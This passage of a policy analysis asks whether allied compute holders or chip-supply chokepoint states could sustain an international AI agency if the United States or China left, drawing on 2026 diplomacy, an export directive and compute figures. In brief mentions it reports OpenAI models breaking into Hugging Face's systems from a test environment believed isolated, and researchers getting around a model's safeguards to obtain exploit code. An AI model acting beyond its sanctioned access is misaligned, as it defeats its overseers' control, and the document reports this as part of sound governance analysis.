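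The argument fails if a state expects to win the race outright. The other side could respond to its exit by abandoning the limits too, but that is no punishment if the other side can no longer catch up. A short head start might be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. A state with a long lead has the most reason to think this way. Concentration therefore reduces the number of governments that must agree, but it can make the most important one less willing to do so.

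### What the two governments agreed in late 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026 are a useful test, although they concerned much looser commitments than an agency would require. Before they began, *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that each side saw the other as the problem. The heads of leading American developers wanted a coordinated slowdown, but *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that President Trump and his allies dismissed their fears as overblown or self-serving.

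The two governments nevertheless moved quickly. Their trade consultations in September included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents and on another round of the dialogue in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

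Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the summit began. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts as a way to keep problems from escalating.

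Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel through which the United States and China could promptly warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models. But as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump ruled out anything more ambitious the day after Xi's visit, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and comparing warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change. Asked about cooperation with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says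 working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump's reasoning is close to that of a player in a prisoner's dilemma who expects to win. He sees little danger in the race and a large benefit in staying ahead, so he thinks joint limits would favor the state in second place. Xi, by contrast, called in Washington for AI to remain under human control. China gives up less by taking that position, because a common limit would also hold back the country that is ahead.

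Some of the companies behaved more like players in a stag hunt. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. Developers can evidently show some restraint without a treaty. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which suggests that developers would find it hard to sustain such restraint alone.

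Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same disagreement as in September, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026) reported a softer position from Trump the next day, but no specific rules followed.

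The meeting's one concrete result on AI concerned its military use. Bessent said afterward that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. He thought competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

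Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, a practice American rules had generally allowed. Washington was thus trying to protect its lead unilaterally while it negotiated.

Scher and colleagues outline stages that could lead to their treaty, and the 2026 talks reached only the earliest of them. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders that rules out certain uses of AI, and the Shenzhen understanding is a partial version of that declaration. The second includes secure channels between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel is a start on the secure channels, but the two governments announced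 nothing that covers the reports or the notice. Verified limits on training come only in the third stage.

The record therefore gives the optimists some support. Two governments alone set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel within a month, despite a trade dispute and an open contest over AI. But incident warnings are useful even when incomplete, and neither side has to slow down to send them. Limits need both leaders, and the government with most of the compute refused them because it was ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

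## Whether states with allied computing power could make up the loss

If the United States left, its allies could keep enforcing the agency's rules on their own territory but could not replace what the agency had lost. Data centres outside the two leading states hold about 18 per cent of the world's compute, and American companies probably own a large part of that. The allies would need years to build a frontier developer of their own, and it would run on American chips. Their markets give them some influence over how American companies test and sell models, but little over how those companies train them. The first half of the fifth premise, that other states with large amounts of compute cannot make up the loss, is therefore mostly right.

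*Allied compute holders* are states that host or own a significant amount of AI compute and are aligned with one of the two leading states. Most, including Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), are aligned with the United States. Simply staying in an agency that the United States had left would strain that relationship.

### What a host state can demand

A data centre is subject to the law of the country it stands in, whoever owns it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy point out that the host government can make cloud companies work with local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay tax. The government can also regulate and inspect a company more easily once it has invested in local buildings.

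A host state could use these powers to enforce an agency's rules. Germany could require an American cloud company near Frankfurt to let inspectors count its chips, report large training runs and wait for approval before starting one. If the company refused, officials could fine it or cut off its electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so even a short shutdown would be expensive.

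But the threat weakens with time. About 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre goes on chips and other computer equipment, which companies replace every three to six years. A company that disliked the agency's rules could run its existing chips until they were out of date and install the next generation in Texas.

Hosting data centers also gives a state mainly the power to block their use. The state doesn't automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there, and a model on local servers soon falls behind if its developer stops updating it.

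Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could inflict real costs by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can with oil. Suppose American companies own 9 per cent of the world's compute in other countries, as in the earlier coverage example. That would be about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, earning at most $4 billion a month. Losing that much would matter to the companies, but the hosts are scattered across Europe, Asia and the Gulf, many depend on the United States for their defence, and their own businesses would be among the first to lose service.

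### How American law reaches the same company

The US government can give the owner of the Frankfurt data centre orders that conflict with Germany's. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a notice under existing export control law that one company needs a licence for particular products. The letter covered re-exports and transfers within other countries as well as exports from the United States.

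According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running model. Earlier controls applied to chips, and the Trump administration had rescinded a 2025 rule on model weights before its main obligations took effect. Lawyers had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

The location of the servers did not protect customers' access. Anthropic, as the supplier, had to comply, so customers who used its models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else.

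A similar letter could forbid an American developer from showing a model to the agency's inspectors, most of whom would be foreign. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can also order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, so the agency would be wise to keep its inspection records off American-owned servers. A company given conflicting orders by the two governments would probably obey Washington, because its headquarters and most of its chips are in the United States.

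The host could still enforce whatever it can check without the company's help. Inspectors can count chips, seal racks and measure how much electricity a building draws. They would usually need the operator's cooperation to find out what the chips are computing. Host states could therefore enforce a ban on large unregistered clusters fairly well, but not a rule about how developers train or test their models.

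### The Oxford plan for a joint developer

Allied states would depend less on American companies if they had a frontier developer of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies build one together. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial talent, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

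Their economic argument is that countries should share the cost of training a model, while each can pay for its own use. The cost of use rises with the number of users, but training costs the same however many countries use the result. Buying American or Chinese models would be cheaper at first, but the supplier could withdraw them. Open-weight models reduce that risk, but they lag behind the best closed models, and governments may stop their release as they become more dangerous. If each country backed its own national champion, they would all pay separately for the same infrastructure.

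Abecassis and colleagues projected what the largest projects would cost:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading chip cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections are based on the estimated costs of two xAI projects, the training of Grok 4 and the cluster behind Grok 3, and on the assumption that costs will keep growing at their past rates of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. The training figures exclude researchers' pay. Each row gives the cost of one project, but a leading developer may undertake several a year.

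The blueprint's projection of cluster costs proved too low within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips cost $3 billion to $5 billion and that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has some 550,000 chips. At that price, Colossus 2 cost between $16 billion and $28 billion, so the leading cluster of mid-2026 was already about as expensive as the one the blueprint expected in 2028.

Allied states also start with far less computing power than the United States. Abecassis and colleagues counted 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The United States therefore had almost 14 times as much as its six partners combined. This ratio is more informative than the totals, which cover only known clusters, a small fraction of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought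 by the end of that year.

The plan would pool the computing power Europe already has or intends to build. This includes the German supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 AI chips; the French supercomputer Alice Recoque; and five EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, which the blueprint expected by 2027. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and other data centres would share some of the work over the network. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for rights to the models, much as states share the costs of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Appointed leaders would make quick decisions under the members' oversight.

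Abecassis and colleagues are more persuasive on talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American companies long ago. To bring them back, the project would have to offer high salaries and enough chips to do leading work, as well as a good cause.

They also argue that the project would not have to match American spending, because developers such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France had come fairly close to the frontier while spending less. China's progress supports this argument, since the country lags by only some months with about a seventh of America's compute. Following the frontier also costs less than leading it, because algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance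 about every eight months. Sixteen months later, matching a $1.1 billion frontier training run would therefore cost about $275 million, even if chips became no cheaper.

If the United States has just left the agency, the blueprint's weakest point is its chip supply. According to its notes, access to enough computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs", and the plan assumes the supply will continue. Washington could refuse to license the chips for a rival project. Whether the states that help to make those chips could prevent this depends on the supply chain, not on how much computing power they have.

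### How quickly allies can build

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give reasons to doubt the blueprint's timetable. Their model, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2026, estimates the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. It adds twelve years of revenue to the site's remaining value, giving less weight to later income, and subtracts the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and tax.

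Delay is the largest cost in the model. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices, $338 million for the loss of typical state tax breaks and $172 million for a moderate tariff on servers.

The model assumes that a typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. At the American rate, Germany's extra 18 months would cost a project more than $800 million. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but by these figures the higher price is only about half as large a handicap as the delay.

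A slow start matters even more for coverage. If the world's compute keeps tripling every year, it grows about fivefold in 18 months. A German site that opened 18 months later than it would have at the American pace would start with only about a fifth of the share of world compute, though newer chips could make up part of the difference.

The timelines are judgments based on a few comparable projects and on research into each country's grid, and they exclude the planning that comes before approval. Timelines vary widely between sites. OpenAI started up the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, whereas the company Colt took six years to open a smaller one in Mumbai after buying the land. The order of the countries is more reliable than the number of months given for each.

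The EU's gigafactories show how long the steps before construction can take. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory. The Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips that same month and was running about 100,000 chips by December. The Commission did not open the bidding until 30 July 2026, when it invited proposals for up to seven sites at a total cost of €30 billion.

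The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories from its own budget and its member states, and perhaps €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of that was committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, so the entire programme would cost less than they spend in three weeks. In mid-November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, still spoke of the seven sites as a plan, Xinhua reported.

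The blueprint's 2027 date now looks unattainable. A site approved by the Commission in January 2027 would open in early 2029 at the American pace and in mid-2030 at the German one. Alice Recoque has also been delayed, from 2026 to 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would hold 700,000 chips, only about a quarter more than Colossus 2 had in mid-2026. If each chip were as powerful as the average one Nvidia made that year, the total would be about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In three months, one site could then train a model with about 60 times the compute used for GPT-4, so Europe would have enough hardware for a single large run. But OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has been quadrupling its compute each year. The seven gigafactories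 together would give a joint project roughly as much compute as OpenAI had in the spring of 2026, but three or four years later.

The sites would also add little to the agency's coverage. Their 2.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 1.5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2027 if that total kept tripling, and a smaller share by the time they opened. To bring coverage back to half after an American exit, states other than China would have to expand their compute 3.4-fold while the United States added nothing.

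Even a successful joint developer would not bring American companies back under the agency's rules. It might make limits on training harder to maintain by adding another competitor, since those limits depend on the least restrained developer at the frontier. It would help more with other tasks, because the agency could study a frontier model before its release and offer poorer members a good model that Washington couldn't switch off. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the project to give its members more weight in negotiations with the United States and China, even if it never takes the lead.

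### The Gulf

The UAE comes first in the Carnegie model, ahead of the United States, because its government can tell state-owned utilities to connect AI projects before other customers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would draw four to five times as much power as all seven European gigafactories together. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

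But this capacity is exposed to war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi. The fighting also disrupted the ports that handle imported building materials. By one estimate, the cost of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf against war rose to $5 million, 19 times the earlier price.

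In their main estimate, which leaves out the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues find an Emirati site worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one. They also estimate that a short war, delaying construction by six months and somewhat raising building and insurance costs, would put the UAE 1.7 per cent behind the United States. A long war, delaying construction by a year and raising those costs further, would put the UAE 7.8 per cent behind, in sixth place. The researchers call these estimates highly uncertain.

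They also doubt that the region could supply enough electricity. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. A 5-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours.

Politics is an even bigger problem for an agency that has lost the United States. The UAE, the allied state that can build fastest, accepted Washington's export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American chips. It is therefore one of the allied states least likely to act independently, and it would probably struggle to enforce the agency's rules on American companies against Washington's wishes.

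Other national programmes have a milder form of the same problem. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American.

### Access to the European market

Allied states may have more power over American companies through their customers than through their data centres. A developer that lost its European customers would lose a noticeable share of its revenue. In the Carnegie model, a 5 per cent rise in revenue increases a data centre's value by about 8.5 per cent, more than twice the advantage of building in the UAE instead of the United States.

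The EU already uses access to its market as leverage. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can order a model off the market. After an American exit, the EU and other members could make sales conditional on following the agency's rules.

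A company would comply with a rule if doing so cost it less than losing its market in the member states. If the members provided a fifth of its profits, the company would accept a testing rule that cost it 2 per cent of its total profits, but not a limit on training that cost it 40 per cent.

A developer trains a model once for all its customers, so a company that followed a European limit on training would also fall behind its rivals in the United States. It could instead sell Europeans an older model that met the limit and keep the newest for everyone else.

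Rules on sales also do not cover models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski note that regulators currently focus on public release and give too little attention to internal use.

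Europe would also harm itself by shutting out the best models. Its companies would lose productivity, and its cybersecurity teams would have weaker tools against hackers who could still get capable models. The threat to shut them out is therefore most credible when the EU demands something a company can provide quickly and easily, such as test results or incident reports.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

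Market leverage depends on the company being free to sell. Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

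The export directive arrived on the afternoon of 12 June. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

A report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards led to the directive. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If it is right, the directive kept allies from using an American model even though a Chinese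 one could do what had worried Washington.

European governments could only object. On 14 June the Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The next day the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity and a reliable partner, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

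Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the directive. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

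Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. These are much like the powers an AI agency would want, and the government obtained them from one company in less than three weeks. European users also got the stricter filter, although their governments took no part in the negotiations.

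Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that European complaints affected the outcome. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that growing foreign revenue gives American developers a reason not to withdraw their models, but they concede that the directive overrode it. A future cut-off could also be easier for Washington. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls in place, the government could shut out foreigners without inconveniencing Americans.

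Washington could also shut out some foreigners and not others. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the exemptions of 26 June allowed access to return selectively, which could make access a tool of diplomacy. After leaving an AI agency, Washington could offer its best models first to allies that left as well. If allies accepted, the agency would lose their compute in addition to the American share.

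Allies can protect themselves against this pressure more easily than they can replace American capacity. For tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run open-weight models for essential services on its own servers. However, the best of these models are Chinese, and the United States was reported in July 2026 to be considering restrictions on them. Allies could keep copies of the models they already had, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

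Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States might deny others its GPS signal led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison suggests that allies may eventually pay for independence, but a frontier model is out of date within months, while a satellite can serve for many years.

### A coalition that includes the United States

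Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies combine their strengths in a loose coalition. The members would speed up one another's investments, do safety research together, and agree on standards for transparency and incident reports. Canada could provide hydroelectric power, Australia sunshine and minerals, and Europe capital. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the United States to lead the coalition and call American technology, capital and leadership "indispensable".

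A coalition of allied states would be a good response to a Chinese exit. The agency would still cover about 90 per cent of the world's compute, and the coalition could help its members build more. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but the coalition would generate more than China if it included India. The coalition's main weakness would be critical minerals, because China dominates their processing. The coalition could keep most frontier companies under common rules, but it could not stop Chinese developers from catching up, so it would not save the agency's limits on training.

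If the United States left, the coalition would lose its leader, most of its compute and nearly all its frontier developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves expect that, without the United States, democracies would either lack the scale to compete with China or have to rely on partners that do not share their outlook. China would be the largest remaining member, and American allies would have to uphold the agency's rules together with Beijing, against the wishes of the US government, which many of them depend on for their defence.

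## Whether states that control the chip supply chain could make up the loss

*Chokepoint states*, whose firms control a step in chip production that others cannot soon replace, have more power over a leading state than allied compute holders do. If they cut off the United States from all new AI chips after its exit, the American share of the world's compute could fall from 72 per cent to about 12 per cent in two years. They are very unlikely to try, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for technology and defence, and American retaliation could stop chip production for everyone.

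The states that control the chip supply chain already use much of their power over it against China, and could use more if China left the agency. The second half of the fifth premise, that control of the supply chain cannot make up the loss, is therefore mostly right if the United States leaves but too pessimistic if China does.

### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, Google or another American company designs the chip, mostly with American software. TSMC then builds the circuits in Taiwan, layer by layer, on a disc of silicon. For each layer, it coats the disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mainly from Japan, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. American and Japanese machines do much of the etching and coating that follows. Finally,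 TSMC packages the chip with high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korea. Chinese companies refine many of the minerals that go into the chips and the machines that make them.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) scored countries from 0 to 4 on their share of chip fabrication, equipment and materials. The United States scored 0.7 and China 0.6, while America's partners together scored 2.5. The score leaves out chip design, where American companies are strongest, but it shows how much physical production takes place outside the United States. As RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* notes, no country or region has a complete chain of its own.

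Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* focuses particularly on TSMC's most advanced wafers, its advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan supplies the first two. About 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

Replacing Taiwan's chip production would be slow. TSMC has been expanding its plans for Arizona since 2020, but by early 2026 only one of six planned factories was running. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by January 2029. Taiwan has called moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible".

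The United States is better placed in memory. SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, but the American company Micron has the rest. To supply the 78 per cent of new compute that went to the United States in early 2026, Micron would need to expand about fivefold. China's main producer planned to start mass production of one generation of this memory in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues considered its ability to do so unproven.

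The table gives rough estimates of how soon a cut-off would disrupt production and how long a replacement would take. The estimates for fabrication and minerals have the best evidence, and the others are guesses.

| Step | Main controller | Disruption begins | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | With the next generation of chips | Several years |
| Advanced lithography | Netherlands | Months for parts and repairs, years for new machines | A decade or more from scratch |
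| Other equipment and materials | Japan and the United States | When stocks run out | A few years for chemicals, longer for machines |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | Almost at once | Five to ten years |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Almost at once | Two to four years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | Several years |
| Critical minerals | China | When stocks run out | About eight years for a rare-earth mine |

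Losing part of an essential input doesn't necessarily stop production. Qatar, which makes 34 per cent of the world's helium, halted production in 2026 because of the war in Iran. Chip factories need the gas, and the shortage reached technology companies by March. Yet Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of computing power for Google doubled between the second and third quarters. Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan also fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, without an obvious effect on chip production. Manufacturers can often draw on stocks, recycle, or buy from someone else, but they have no such alternatives for ASML's best machines.

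### New chips and old ones

A cut-off stops the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones running. Once a chip is working in a Texas data centre, its owner needs little from Taiwan or South Korea except spare parts.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute when the United States leaves, 72 of them on American territory. World compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, and all the new chips go to other countries. If *s* is the share of the state that left and *g* is the yearly growth factor, its share after *t* years is

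*s* / *gᵗ*.

The American share would fall below half in about five months, to 29 per cent (72 of 250 units) after one year, and to 12 per cent (72 of 625) after two. If every other state stayed in the agency, its coverage would rise from 28 per cent to 71 per cent after one year and 88 per cent after two. The assumed growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is realistic, since Epoch AI found that the world's compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year.

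An embargo would leave the United States with its existing compute. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its roughly 14 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations a year, nearly as many as Belfield projected for a frontier training run in 2030. American companies also use much of their compute for advertising and other services, and could move some of it to training. An embargo would therefore not preserve the agency's limits on training, because frontier companies could keep training for a year or more on the chips they had.

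Without new chips, American data centres would fall behind over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the chips in leading systems improved 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, after two years new chips elsewhere would each be about two and a half times as powerful as the best ones in American data centres.

### Who would take the chips

The calculation is an upper bound, because other countries could not absorb all the new chips. They received 22 per cent of new compute in early 2026, so to take all of it they would have to buy four and a half times as much as they do now. Europe's planned gigafactories would take only a small part of the increase.

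The chips would also need electricity. The *Europe 2031* forecast implies that the world is adding roughly 15 to 20 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, most of it in the United States. The seven European gigafactories together would use about one gigawatt.

If no one else wanted the chips that America would have bought, factories would have to cut production by more than three-quarters. The other states would then add 33 units in the first year and about 83 in the second. The American share would still fall, to 54 and then 33 per cent, but only because the world was building far less compute. Chip companies would lose most of their customers, and TSMC earned about three-quarters of its revenue from North America in 2025.

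China, a member of the agency, could use many of the chips. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 it will have enough spare electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centres with American-quality hardware, more than the United States and its partners combined. If half of the new chips went to China, it would have 34 per cent of the world's compute after a year and would overtake the United States. An embargo meant to punish the United States would therefore make China dominant, an outcome that Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands would strongly oppose.

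Most of the chips are also American designs, so TSMC cannot simply make Nvidia's processors and sell them to someone else. The remaining states would need their own designs, and developers would have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei's hardware suggests how difficult that can be.

The United States would have some production at home. If factories in Arizona and elsewhere gave it a tenth of the world's new compute, its share of total compute would be 35 per cent after one year and 20 per cent after two. The chips from those factories would also need packaging and memory, and most advanced packaging still takes place in Taiwan.

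Some chips would also get through the embargo, as they have reached China despite years of American enforcement. American companies own data centres in other countries and could use them remotely, so an embargo would have to apply to those companies in every country where they build.

### If China left

The United States and its partners already use the chokepoints against China. Since 2020 they have gradually cut Chinese companies off from foreign factories that make advanced AI chips, and later from the best chipmaking machines and memory. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC, according to Goujon and colleagues.

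Suppose China started with 10 of the world's 100 units of compute and could add only what it made itself, about 3 per cent of new compute. Its share would fall to 6 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after two. The agency would then cover about 96 per cent of the world's compute, up from 90 per cent on the day China left.

A bigger problem than coverage is that Chinese developers are only months behind. After a Chinese exit, limits on training would fail unless the embargo lengthened that lag, and the evidence that it could is mixed. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China's gap with the United States was mainly one of compute. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, meaning those in use at any one moment, and that Chinese developers were "far from being able to train" one that large. Yet Chinese developers narrowed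 the gap in capability even though American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues attribute this partly to better algorithms and partly to smuggled chips, rented foreign compute, and training on the outputs of American models. Closing the last three routes might slow China more than the spending figures suggest.

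The chokepoint states could go further by refusing to repair the machines China already has. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would force companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to stop servicing and supplying parts for restricted equipment in Chinese factories. Without maintenance, the machines would eventually wear out. This would reduce the output of existing factories, whereas a ban on new machines mainly stops China from building more factories.

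States that control the chip supply chain will probably become less able to make up the loss. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, but their sales there have been shrinking slightly while those of China's five largest toolmakers have grown about 36 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the equipment controls as making large-scale production more expensive for China, not impossible.

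A threat to cut off chips deters a state from leaving only if the state is receiving them. China would have more to lose by leaving if joining the agency had given it access to advanced chips, but its government might then keep subsidising domestic production as insurance, and any chips it had already bought would stay in the country.

China has its own chokepoint. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to Goujon and colleagues. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reported that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and is the source of more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers.

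In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade magnets and products with as little as 0.1 per cent of certain Chinese rare earths, even between two other countries. The rule would have covered nearly all high-performance magnets, including those in chipmaking machines. China postponed it for a year as part of a trade truce, and the United States suspended a new export rule aimed at subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Goujon and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce the Chinese rule everywhere, but think threatening to enforce it selectively might be enough.

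The other states that control parts of the chip supply chain would face the same threat of Chinese rare-earth restrictions if they tightened their controls after China left. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to develop on average, and Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence for about 15 years. According to RIETI, China's restrictions had not yet directly reduced chip production, so their effect on an AI agency's members remains uncertain.

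### If the United States left

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how governments use shared networks against one another. Finance, communications and supply chains tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others its use (the "chokepoint effect").

One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 over the European Union's objections, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks because it could not risk American penalties. The United States had more power over SWIFT than the European Union did, even though SWIFT is based in Europe.

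ASML is in a similar position. It makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US government could block their export. The Netherlands could retaliate by banning sales of new machines, but that would take years to affect the supply of chips. It could also refuse parts and repairs to factories in the United States, but most American AI chips are made on machines in Taiwan. To cut off those chips, the Dutch government would have to cut off TSMC and everyone it supplies, or persuade Taiwan to join the embargo. The Stimson Center considers the Netherlands unlikely to restrict Taiwan's access to the machines.

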